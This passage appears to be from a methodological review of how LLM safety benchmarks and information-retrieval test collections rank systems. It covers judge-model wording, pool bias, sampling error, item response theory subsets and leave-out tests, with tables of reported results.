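| Instructions | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role, first wording | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Whole response, expert role, first wording | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
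| Whole response, no role, third wording | 37.5% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Stricter instructions shifted the models' rates by different amounts. Between the first and last rows, DeepSeek V3's rate rises by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about one, while MiniMax M2's falls. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap places twice.

Across all pairs of versions, the average τ between rankings was 0.89. With six models, this is slightly less than one swapped pair out of 15, and the swaps were mostly in the middle of the ranking. Zhang redrew the 400 prompts at random 1,000 times and checked whether any two versions put a given pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 84% of the draws for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A draw counts even if only one of the 12 versions orders the pair differently, so these figures are much higher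 than the chance that two particular versions would differ. DeepSeek V3 was almost always ranked as the least safe.

The harm rate varied by 39.6 points between versions on the 100 copyright prompts, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Much of this variation may therefore come from an unclear rule about when a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. Harm rates might vary much less on a benchmark without such prompts.

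In a further test, Zhang divided the versions among three judge models, and the average τ dropped to 0.74, or about two swapped pairs. Each judge model received different instructions, so the drop may not be due to the change of judge alone. The study shows that a ranking can depend on the wording, but without human labels it can't show which wording is best or whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own responses fairly.

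### Filling missing judgements in search

Search researchers have tested the remedy more directly by deleting human judgements, having a language model replace them, and comparing the new ranking with the old. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) did this with three years of TREC's Deep Learning track in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*. They randomly deleted between 10% and 90% of the judgements that marked a passage as relevant to some degree, then had a language model relabel those passages. They gave the model the query, the passage and two examples of each label.

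The table shows τ between the original ranking and the ranking after 90% of these judgements had been deleted.

| Treatment of the deleted judgements | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 labels them | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Vicuna-7B labels them | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Count them as not relevant | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Both language models did far better than the usual convention, but the test favoured them in two ways. Random deletion affects all systems to a similar degree, whereas in practice a new system has many unjudged documents and the pooled systems have few. The researchers also deleted only relevant passages, so the test would have done little to penalise a judge that called everything relevant. In practice, most documents that assessors haven't read are irrelevant, and a judge that labels too many of them relevant would overrate a new system.

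A good ranking didn't require accurate scores either. When Upadhyay and colleagues applied the method to BM25 on newer data, its original score of 0.263 became 0.272 with GPT-3.5's labels and 0.155 with Vicuna's.

### Removing one system at a time

*Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to the situation of a new system whose results have not been judged. In conversational search, a user asks a series of related questions, and systems can interpret the later ones differently and so return different documents. The researchers ran a leave-out test on each system in two TREC collections, which had 28 and 38 participating systems. They then had a language model label the documents that had lost their judgements, and measured how many places each system moved from its original rank.

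Systems with more unjudged documents moved further from their original ranks when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but with Llama-3.1, a much smaller model, systems stayed near their original ranks however many judgements were missing. In a second test, which removed all of one team's systems, filling the gaps with Llama's labels also reproduced the original ranking better than leaving them unfilled.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues credit Llama's success to closer agreement with human assessors, but their figures contradict this. With a single example, Llama's κ with the human labels was only 0.02 to 0.06, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for GPT-3.5. Further training on human labels raised Llama's κ to between 0.62 and 0.73, but they didn't use that version to fill the gaps. It is therefore unclear why the original model succeeded, and it would be risky to expect the same success elsewhere.

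GPT-3.5 did much better when it replaced every human judgement instead of only the missing ones. The resulting rankings correlated with the human rankings at τ = 0.86 and 0.90 on the two collections, despite the low κ. The researchers therefore recommend having GPT-3.5 relabel the whole pool rather than just fill the gaps.

Discarding human labels could help because GPT-3.5 tends to label too many documents relevant. If it labels every document, all systems' scores rise by roughly the same amount. If it labels only the documents without human labels, the new system's score rises most, so the error varies by system.

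The scores for *Do-Not-Answer* show the same effect on a safety benchmark. The human annotators and the classifier Longformer both ranked ChatGPT as safer than Claude, but Longformer gave both models higher harm rates. If ChatGPT had been added later with only its Longformer harm rate of 2.1%, and Claude had kept its human-annotated rate of 1.7%, ChatGPT would have ranked as less safe than Claude. This error can occur whenever a benchmark adds automatic scores for new models to a table of human scores for old ones.

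### Soboroff's objection

Ian Soboroff of NIST, who also worked on the TREC-8 experiment with modern systems, has a more basic objection to automatic judgement. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), he argues that judging a document's relevance is the same task that a search system performs. A language model that supplies the labels is therefore a kind of search system, and the evaluation treats its output as perfect. No system can score higher than one that reproduces the judge's decisions, so the evaluation cannot show that a system is better than the judge.

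Suppose ten documents are relevant and the judge recognises eight. A system that returns those eight gets a perfect score, while a better system that returns all ten appears to have made two mistakes.

Judge errors limit a safety benchmark most when it measures the safest models. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a model that never gives a harmful response will still have a measured harm rate of about 0.2%. That is above the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade, so the model would miss that grade unless the grading allowed for the judge's error. The score also won't reflect improvements that the judge can't recognise. For example, if the judge overlooks a certain kind of bad medical advice, eliminating that advice won't change a model's score.

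Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, who mix human and automatic judgement, accept part of the objection. They warn that training systems on language-model labels and then evaluating them on such labels could reinforce a language model's biases. They propose basing the judge on human labels, either by including examples in its instructions or by training it on them. They also found that, by one common measure, GPT-3.5's labels ranked the ten best systems on one collection in the same order as human labels did. A ceiling should affect the best systems first, but these date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about later systems that may be better than GPT-3.5 at recognising relevance.

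*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* proposes that people judge a shallow pool of each system's top results and a language model label the documents further down. The results that count most in the score then have human labels, so the model's limits matter less. For the systems in the pool, this answers Soboroff's objection well.

It helps less with a new system, whose top results human assessors may never have seen. On a safety benchmark, it doesn't help with a new model at all unless people read some of the model's responses, because old labels rarely apply to new responses. Reading a random sample from each new model would provide human labels where the ceiling matters. The benchmark's makers could also use the sample to estimate r and f for that model and correct its score, instead of using the pool's values.

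## How the number of prompts affects the ranking

Even if people judged every response correctly, a ranking would still depend on which prompts the benchmark used. Different prompts on the same subjects would lead to different failures, and two models with similar scores might swap places. Adding prompts reduces this sampling error, but not the errors from judging only some models' responses.

### The sampling error in a difference between two models

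All the models in a benchmark answer the same prompts, so evaluators can compare two of them prompt by prompt. Let x be the share of prompts on which only model A gives a harmful response, and y the share on which only model B does. Model A's harm rate minus model B's is x − y, because prompts on which both models or neither give a harmful response don't affect the difference.

To find the sampling error, score each prompt 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. The average score is x − y and the average squared score is x + y, so the variance of the scores is x + y − (x − y)². With n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

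SE = √[(x + y − (x − y)²) / n].

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured difference and the one that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give.

Suppose model A has a harm rate of 5% and model B has 3%. Only A fails on x = 4% of prompts, only B fails on y = 2%, and both fail on 1%. With 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0596/400), or 1.2 percentage points. If the measured difference is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4. The interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with the two models being equally safe.

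Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of prompts this requires is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (x + y − (x − y)²) / (x − y)².

For A and B, n is about 1,170. With only 400 prompts, the power is about 37%. B would still appear safer in roughly 95% of samples, but the difference would usually not be statistically significant.

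The required number also depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts.

| Prompts on which both models fail | x | y | Standard error with 400 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 3% | 1.4 points | about 1,560 |
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1.2 points | about 1,170 |
| 3% (all of B's failures) | 2% | 0% | 0.7 points | about 385 |

Smaller gaps take many more prompts to confirm. If the gap between A and B were 1 point instead of 2, with x + y still at 6%, confirming it would take about 4,700 prompts. Confirming the two-response gap between ChatGPT and Claude in *Do-Not-Answer* would take about 3,700 prompts if Claude had failed on all the prompts that ChatGPT failed on, and about 55,000 if they had no failures in common.

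These calculations treat the prompts as independent. If a benchmark contains ten rewordings of each request, a model that fails on one will often fail on the others, and the real standard error is larger than the formula gives. Comparing many models also produces some statistically significant differences by chance. If 15 models were all equally safe, testing all 105 pairs at the 5% level would produce about five such differences.

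### Why more prompts can make a wrong order look certain

An estimate can be wrong because of chance or because of a systematic error, which statisticians call bias. On average,

squared error = bias² + variance.

Quadrupling the number of prompts cuts the variance, which is the square of the standard error, to a quarter. The bias does not change, because the same faulty judgement applies to every new prompt.

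Suppose an automatic judge detects all of B's harmful responses but only 40% of A's, and never flags a harmless response. A's measured harm rate falls from 5% to 2%, while B's stays at 3%. The true difference is 2 points, but the measured difference is −1 point on average, a bias of −3 points. If the judge misses A's harmful responses equally often whether or not B's response is also harmful, x becomes 1.6% and y becomes 2.6%.

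| Prompts | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for A's rate minus B's | Typical total error | Chance that A wrongly ranks as safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 points | −3.0 to 1.0 | 3.2 points | 84% |
| 1,600 | 0.5 points | −2.0 to 0.0 | 3.0 points | 97% |
| 6,400 | 0.3 points | −1.5 to −0.5 | 3.0 points | over 99.9% |

With 400 prompts, the interval is at least wide enough to include zero. With 6,400, the total error is almost the same, but the result would be clear, statistically significant and in the wrong direction.

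Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate the same effect with real data in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which users rated every response for satisfaction. To imitate selective judging, they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as they added labels, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A weak correlation between being labelled and being rejected, only 0.029 at one sample size, was enough to cause this.

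### How many queries search evaluations need

Search researchers have studied sampling error by varying the number of queries. Rahman, Kutlu and Lease summarise the main results in *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (2020). Ellen Voorhees found that TREC-6 rankings were relatively unstable with 5 or 10 queries and stable with 25 or more. Chris Buckley and Voorhees calculated how often different measures lead to the wrong conclusion about which system is better, and recommended at least 25 queries. William Webber and colleagues recommended 150 to show with statistical confidence that one system is better than another.

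The higher number reflects a stricter goal, since ruling out chance takes more evidence than getting the order right most of the time. Likewise, if ties are ignored, a little over 100 prompts would put models A and B in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 1,170 for 80% power.

Tetsuya Sakai's method for choosing the number of queries is also a power calculation. The organisers choose the smallest difference they want to detect, the significance level and the power. They then estimate from earlier data how much scores vary between queries, and calculate how many queries they need.

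Safety benchmarks can use the method but not the recommended numbers. A search query's score is based on many documents, whereas a prompt usually produces a single verdict, and harmful verdicts are rare. A model with a 3% harm rate would average fewer than one harmful response per 25 prompts.

### Many queries or deep pools

With a fixed budget, search evaluators can judge many documents for each of a few queries, or only a few documents for each of many queries. The second approach, shallow judging, can work well for ranking the systems in the pool. Ganguly and Yilmaz (2023), in *Query-specific Variable Depth Pooling via Query Performance Prediction*, kept the queries fixed, simulated shallower pools and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full judgements.

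| Collection | Pool depth | Documents judged per query | Known relevant documents found | τ with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 10 | 240 | 41% | 0.92 |
| TREC-8 | 30 | 621 | 66% | 0.97 |
| TREC-8 | 50 | 960 | 82% | 0.99 |
| Deep Learning passages, 2019 | 1 | 9 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Deep Learning passages, 2019 | 3 | 20 | 47% | 0.71 |
| Deep Learning passages, 2019 | 5 | 31 | 65% | 0.94 |

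On TREC-8, a pool of depth 10 preserved most of the order of the systems and cost a quarter as much as depth 50, so the same budget would cover four times as many queries. But it missed 59% of the known relevant documents. These omissions did little damage to the order because every ranked system had contributed to the pool, but they could do much more harm to a new system that hadn't contributed.

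Rahman and colleagues tested this directly on TREC's 2004 Robust track, which had 249 queries and 14 participating teams. They built pools from only some teams' results, then ranked every team's systems. They varied the number of queries from 50 to 249 and the pool depth from 20 to 100. They compared rankings using a version of τ that gives more weight to the top ranks.

Adding queries didn't bring the ranking of all the systems any closer to the original, but adding teams or deepening the pool did. With 50 queries, reaching a τ of 0.9 took seven teams at a pool depth of 20, or three teams at a depth of 80. The split between bias and variance predicts this, because more queries can't make up for documents that the pooled systems tend to miss. Rahman and colleagues caution that they varied the queries on only one collection, a fairly small one with no manual runs, and never used fewer than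 50 queries.

Earlier studies disagree about which approach is better overall. According to the same paper, Ben Carterette and colleagues concluded from TREC's Million Query track that judging many queries shallowly gives a more reliable evaluation. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues preferred judging fewer queries deeply if evaluators choose the queries intelligently, or if the comparison includes easily overlooked factors such as the time needed to write queries and the extra errors in shallow judging.

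For a safety benchmark, the closest equivalent to a deeper pool is judging more models' responses to each prompt. A budget of 3,000 judgements could cover three models on 1,000 prompts or ten models on 300. If x is 4% and y is 2%, the standard error would be 0.8 points with 1,000 prompts and 1.4 points with 300. The larger prompt set is better for comparing the three judged models with each other. If the benchmark also ranks the other seven, the smaller set may be better, because judgements of three models' responses rarely apply to other models' responses.

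### More prompts or more raters

Evaluators can also spend the budget on several ratings of each response. Suppose k people rate each response to n prompts, and their disagreements are random. The variance of the average rating is

(V₁ + V₂/k) / n,

where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ is the variance between ratings of the same response. Extra raters reduce only V₂/k, while extra prompts reduce both parts. For a fixed total of T ratings, n = T/k, so the variance becomes (kV₁ + V₂)/T. It is lowest when k = 1.

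*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a matching result for human ratings of machine translation. Rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

However, a single rating can introduce bias. If each rater wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful, a single rating adds about 2 points to a safe model's harm rate, no matter how many prompts are used. A majority vote of three adds only about 0.12 points if the raters make their mistakes independently. As with an automatic judge's false alarms, the error matters most if it differs between models or if the benchmark has a strict threshold.

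The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study of how to divide a rating budget between examples and raters. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used a simulator based on five datasets of human ratings, covering toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They simulated ratings for two models, one worse by a controlled amount, and tested thousands of ways to divide the budget. About 1,000 ratings were often enough to detect the difference reliably if the budget was divided well, but a poor division could fail even with a much larger budget.

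The best split between examples and raters depended on the measure. Many examples with a few raters each worked better for measuring agreement with the majority's verdict, while the full spread of opinion was better measured with fewer examples and usually more than ten raters for each. A harm rate based on majority votes is closer to the first measure, so the result favours more prompts. But it may not apply exactly, because the simulation compared models by how well they predicted human ratings, not by how often their own responses were harmful.

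Two related papers also find advantages in more ratings per example. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which uses seven datasets, reports that collecting more ratings on each of fewer examples can make a comparison more reproducible while requiring fewer ratings overall. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for differences between raters makes results less statistically significant, so evaluators need a larger budget than they might expect. It recommends more ratings per example, combined with measures that reflect the spread of ratings.

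### Sending the same prompt more than once

A model can also respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this changes the verdict. He sent 876 harmful requests 20 times each to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Automatic judges labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

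The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from disagreement about partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label when there were three labels. With two labels, the average was 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single response had the same label as the majority of responses at that temperature. The share was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1. The remaining 1 to 10% of labels would change the harm rate by fewer points than that, because some prompts would look safer than usual and others less safe, and these errors partly cancel. Larsen did not measure how stable the model rankings were.

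Some of the instability came from the judge. At temperature 0, the label changed for 81 prompts with Qwen 2.5, and for at least nine of these, the judge gave different labels to identical text. Consistency is also weak evidence of safety, since Gemma 3 had the most consistent labels of the four models but the lowest refusal rate.

The earlier formula also shows how much collecting several responses per prompt reduces the standard error of a harm rate, if V₂ is the variance between a model's responses to the same prompt. In an invented example, a model always fails on 3% of prompts, fails half the time on another 4%, and never fails on the rest. Its harm rate is 5%, with V₁ = 0.0375 and V₂ = 0.01. On 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.09 points with one response per prompt and 0.98 with ten. Using 493 prompts with one response each would also give a standard error of 0.98 points, but with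 493 responses instead of 4,000.

Repeating prompts is more useful if the benchmark's makers can't write more of them, or if they want to know how often a particular prompt leads to harm. If they want to rank models by their average harm rate, new prompts are usually a better use of the budget.

### Item response theory

Some researchers take the opposite approach and look for a small set of prompts that gives almost the same ranking as the full benchmark. They use item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams. The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each prompt a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the usual version, the probability of a safe response is

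P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability (θ) equals the prompt's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of responding safely. The prompt's discrimination (a) determines how quickly that chance changes with ability. On a prompt with b = 1 and a = 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 respond safely 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the prompt separates the models less well. A prompt's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of responding safely. For the prompt with a = 2, this is 1 when θ = 1 but only 0.07 when θ = 3, because a model with that much ability almost always responds safely.

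Evaluators estimate a and b from the responses of models that have taken the full test. They can then use the same informative prompts for every later model. In adaptive testing, they instead choose each prompt based on the model's earlier responses, as an examiner might ask harder questions after several correct answers.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, estimated the prompts' parameters from the other models, and compared the ten models' ranking on the selected prompts with their ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement between rankings, which is also 1 when the order is identical.

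| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts used | ρ, adaptive selection | ρ, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection greatly reduced the number of prompts needed on AIR-Bench, but random selection almost matched it at 38 prompts, with a ρ of 0.93 against 0.94. Spagliardi and colleagues think this is because only a few prompts distinguish well between models. Once adaptive selection has used them, it has little advantage left, while a larger random sample starts to include them by chance. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection, and on SafetyBench it reached a ρ of 0.90 with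 about 556 prompts, fewer than any other method needed.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 192 models and eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, ten adaptively chosen prompts produced a ranking that correlated with the full ranking at ρ = 0.92 to 0.94, and predicted the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. With 25 prompts, this reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random prompts predicted scores at least as well as adaptively chosen ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

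Both studies measure how well a short test reproduces the full one, including the full test's mistakes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored responses with each benchmark's prescribed judge. If that judge misses one model's harmful responses, a short test that perfectly reproduces the full test's ranking will put the model in the same wrong place.

### Similar models and stronger models

A high ρ or τ can hide frequent errors in ranking similar models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full test. They used published results for several hundred models on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, not safety, and compared four methods of selecting prompts with random sampling. They called the ranking of a pair consistent if it matched the full test at least 80% of the time.

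With ten questions, no method could consistently rank models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions. For models 2 points apart, no method was right more than 65% of the time. Ranking similar models consistently often took as many as 250 questions, and by then random sampling was competitive with the selection methods. Among models with 8 billion parameters, 25 questions were too few to rank 51% of the pairs consistently.

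These thresholds won't carry over exactly to safety benchmarks, because differences between low harm rates vary less from sample to sample than differences between mid-range accuracies. But safety rankings, such as the one from *Do-Not-Answer*, also include models with close scores. A model with a 1% harm rate would pass all of 50 random prompts about 61% of the time, and one with a 2% harm rate about 36%, so 50 random prompts would often fail to separate them. Carefully selected prompts could do better, but only if they still distinguish between models this safe.

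That is harder to ensure for models stronger than those used to select the prompts. Kawano and colleagues report that Zhang and others (2025) examined methods that use earlier models' results to choose questions and then predict the full score. When the tested model was more accurate than the earlier ones, none of these methods consistently predicted the full score better than the average score on a random subset did. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that estimates of a prompt's difficulty and discrimination apply only to the group of models used to produce them. Both item response studies chose their test models at random from the same group as the rest, so neither tested a new generation of models.

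Random subsets can also misrank models if the draw is unlucky. According to *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), part of the error is common to all models, because the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. This part shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. The rest of the error differs by model and can cause swaps. *HoloCosm* (2026) found substantial variation between ten random draws on three benchmarks outside safety. It also notes that benchmark makers usually fix one subset and reuse it, so a bad draw affects every later comparison.

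Selecting prompts from earlier models' results can also create a form of pool bias. Both item response studies discard prompts on which the models hardly differ, since these don't help show which of those models is safer, but a new model might fail on them. For example, evaluators who selected prompts using only the Llama and Qwen models in the study by Mishra and colleagues would have discarded the 43 prompts on which all three Gemma models, and no others, failed. A random tenth of the full prompt set would have included about four of them.

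## Measuring pool bias by leaving models out

One way to measure pool bias is to treat some pooled models, such as the Gemma models, as if they had never been in the pool. An evaluator hides the judgements those models contributed, rescores the models as newcomers, and checks how far they move from their original ranks. Search researchers have used versions of this leave-out test since the 1990s, and it can be adapted to safety benchmarks.

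### The test, step by step

The test needs a set of models whose outputs already have judgements.

1. Score and rank the models using every judgement. This is the reference ranking.
2. Choose a model or family, and delete the judgements of outputs that no other model supplied.
3. Rescore the models, applying the benchmark's usual rule to any output that has lost its judgement.
4. Record the change in the left-out model's score, the change in its rank, the number of swaps, and τ between the new ranking and the reference ranking.
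5. Restore the judgements and repeat with the next model or family.

All four results are worth recording because τ alone can be misleadingly high. In a ranking of 15 models, one newcomer can be in at most 14 swapped pairs, so τ can't fall below 0.73 even if the newcomer drops from first to last.

Sakai and colleagues left each of nine teams out of a web-search evaluation in turn. To treat one team as new, they deleted 1,612 of the 29,522 judgements, which covered documents that only that team had contributed. Two other teams had contributed so few documents that no other team had that leaving them out changed almost nothing. A small change may therefore mean only that the left-out systems resemble others in the pool.

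### Why related models should be left out together

Suppose A1 and A2 are two versions of one search system. Each returns ten relevant documents, nine of them the same, and no other system returns any of these documents. Leaving out A1 alone deletes one judgement, because A2 also supplied the other nine documents. Leaving out both deletes all eleven judgements, so A1 loses credit for all ten of its documents. The second result better indicates how a new system from an unfamiliar team would score.

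*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports the test with single runs left out and with whole teams left out, because each team's runs were similar. Leaving out whole teams gave lower agreement with the original ranking, but τ was still 0.98 on nDCG@20 and 0.95 on recall. The overview calls the team version the more adequate test.

For language models, the equivalent of a team is a model family or a developer. The Gemma models' shared failures are a reason to leave out a whole family. The boundaries aren't always clear, since one company may adapt a model that another company released. Evaluators can run the test at several levels, leaving out single models, then families, then all of a developer's models. If the error grows at each level, the narrower tests understated the bias because related models were still in the pool.

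### Adapting the test to a safety benchmark

In search, a left-out system keeps its judgements for the documents that other systems also returned. On a safety benchmark, a left-out model loses nearly all its judgements, so if the benchmark counts unjudged responses as safe, almost any model would rank first when left out. The test is more useful when the benchmark has another way to score new models.

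- If the benchmark copies labels from similar responses, the evaluator deletes the family's labels, applies the matching rule using the other families' labels, and compares the resulting harm rates with the human ones.
- If the benchmark uses an automatic judge, the evaluator keeps the family's labels out of everything that shapes the judge, including its training data, the examples in its instructions and the choice of threshold. The family's human labels then show the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on unfamiliar models.
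- If earlier models' results determined which prompts to include, the evaluator chooses the prompts again without the family.

The published scores for *Do-Not-Answer* allow a small version of the second test. A Longformer classifier scored each model after training on human labels for the other five models. In the table, the left-out model has its Longformer score and the other five keep their human scores.

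| Model left out | Harm rate, people | Harm rate as a newcomer | Rank | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2 → 3 | 1 |
| Claude | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3 → tied for 3 | 0, with one new tie |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4 → 4 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 5.5% | 5.0% | 5 → 5 | 0 |
| ChatGLM2 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 6 → 6 | 0 |

The four safest models look more harmful when they are left out of the training data, while the two most harmful look safer. The test is too lenient for ChatGPT and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, because Longformer still trained on one when it scored the other. A version of the test that left out whole model families would exclude both.

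Adding random errors to the labels is a poor substitute for this test. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, describes 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on how often its automatic judge had disagreed with other labels. The model rankings stayed similar, with an average Spearman's ρ of 0.93 to 0.98, but the paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random flips tend to affect similar models to a similar degree, whereas a judge might mislabel responses from one model family much more often than those from another.

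*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. It concerns judges that read records of the steps AI agents take to carry out tasks. A judge's error rates can depend on the records, so evaluators can't generally assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. The paper leaves testing its proposed method on real agent evaluations to future work.

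### Leaving out six families of retrieval models

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) reports a family-level test on retrieval models, which find documents for a language model to use in its answers. The test compared 11 systems on four datasets. Five systems used embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, five combined embeddings with BM25's word matching, and one used BM25 alone. The language model GPT-4.1 judged every document that any system ranked in its top 100.

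The researchers divided the systems into six families, one for each embedding model and one for BM25. They left out each family in turn and treated documents that only that family had contributed as not relevant. The last column of the table separately compares the rankings from GPT-4.1's labels with those from published human labels.

| Dataset | Queries | Swaps from leaving families out | Largest loss in nDCG@10 | Pairs ordered differently by GPT-4.1 and human labels |
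|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 8 | 0.033 | 6 of 55 |
| TREC-COVID | 50 | 10 | 0.055 | 12 of 55 |
| FinRAGBench-V (finance) | 536 | 1 | 0.012 | 6 of 55 |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 500 | 0 | 0.008 | 5 of 55 |

If the swap counts are totals over all six families, they come from 105 comparisons per dataset, each between a left-out system and another system. Pool bias would then have reversed about one comparison in ten on TREC-COVID and none on NQ.

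Nelson and colleagues attribute the small effect on NQ to greater overlap between the families' results. Their overall figures don't show greater overlap on NQ, because pooling saved 65% to 67% of the judgements on every dataset. The overlap may have been greater among the relevant documents near the top of the rankings, which matter most to nDCG@10.

The grouping could also have hidden some bias. Two of the five embedding models came from the same company, Nomic, but the researchers treated them as separate families. Leaving out BM25 was an even weaker test, because the five combined systems also used its results and could keep many of its documents in the pool.

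When the researchers judged each newcomer's new documents, all 19 swaps disappeared. This had to happen because those judgements restored the full pool that had produced the reference ranking. The result shows how much the missing judgements had distorted the rankings, but not whether GPT-4.1 had labelled the documents correctly. On TREC-COVID, judging every document would remove the 10 swaps caused by pool bias but leave the 12 disagreements with human judgement. Nelson and colleagues argue that most of the disagreements across the four datasets are within the sampling error of the human rankings.

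### Tests in which newcomers kept their places

The TREC Deep Learning track needed a more complicated test because its judgements came from two sources. Assessors first judged the top 10 results from each run. A classifier called HiCAL then learned from those judgements and repeatedly chose the unjudged document most likely to be relevant. If evaluators deleted a team's documents from the pool, HiCAL might find them again.

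According to *TREC Deep Learning Track*, the organisers therefore simulated the whole process. They deleted a team's unique relevant documents from the initial pool, ran HiCAL on what remained, and stopped once it had selected as many documents as in the original evaluation. Because HiCAL breaks ties at random, they ran 120 trials: ten with all the teams and ten with each of 11 teams left out. On the 2019 document task, most runs had the same rank in most trials, and any changes in rank were small. Ranks on the passage task varied even less.

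This is good evidence that the rankings didn't depend on any one team, but the simulation couldn't find new relevant documents. If HiCAL selected a document that the assessors hadn't judged, the organisers counted it as not relevant. Safety benchmarks can't fix a pool this way because they have no collection to search.

The newcomers in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) were real systems that had never been pooled. TREC-8 received 129 runs but pooled only 71, which left 58 for the test. The study used eight methods to choose which 100 or 300 of the roughly 1,700 judgements per query to keep, then compared the resulting rankings with those from the full judgements. The table gives τ for three of the methods, with mean average precision as the score.

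| Method of choosing documents | Judgements per query | τ, 71 pooled runs | τ, 58 unpooled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-k pooling | 100 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Depth-k pooling | 300 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| MaxMean | 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| MaxMean | 300 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| NTCIR order | 100 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NTCIR order | 300 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

MaxMean uses the judgements so far to choose documents from the systems most likely to supply relevant ones. With 100 judgements per query, depth-k pooling swapped the order of about 9% of the unpooled pairs and 4.5% of the pooled pairs. MaxMean halved the error for unpooled runs, and increasing the number of judgements to 300 reduced it further. The NTCIR order, which puts popular documents first, did better on unpooled runs than on pooled ones with 100 judgements.

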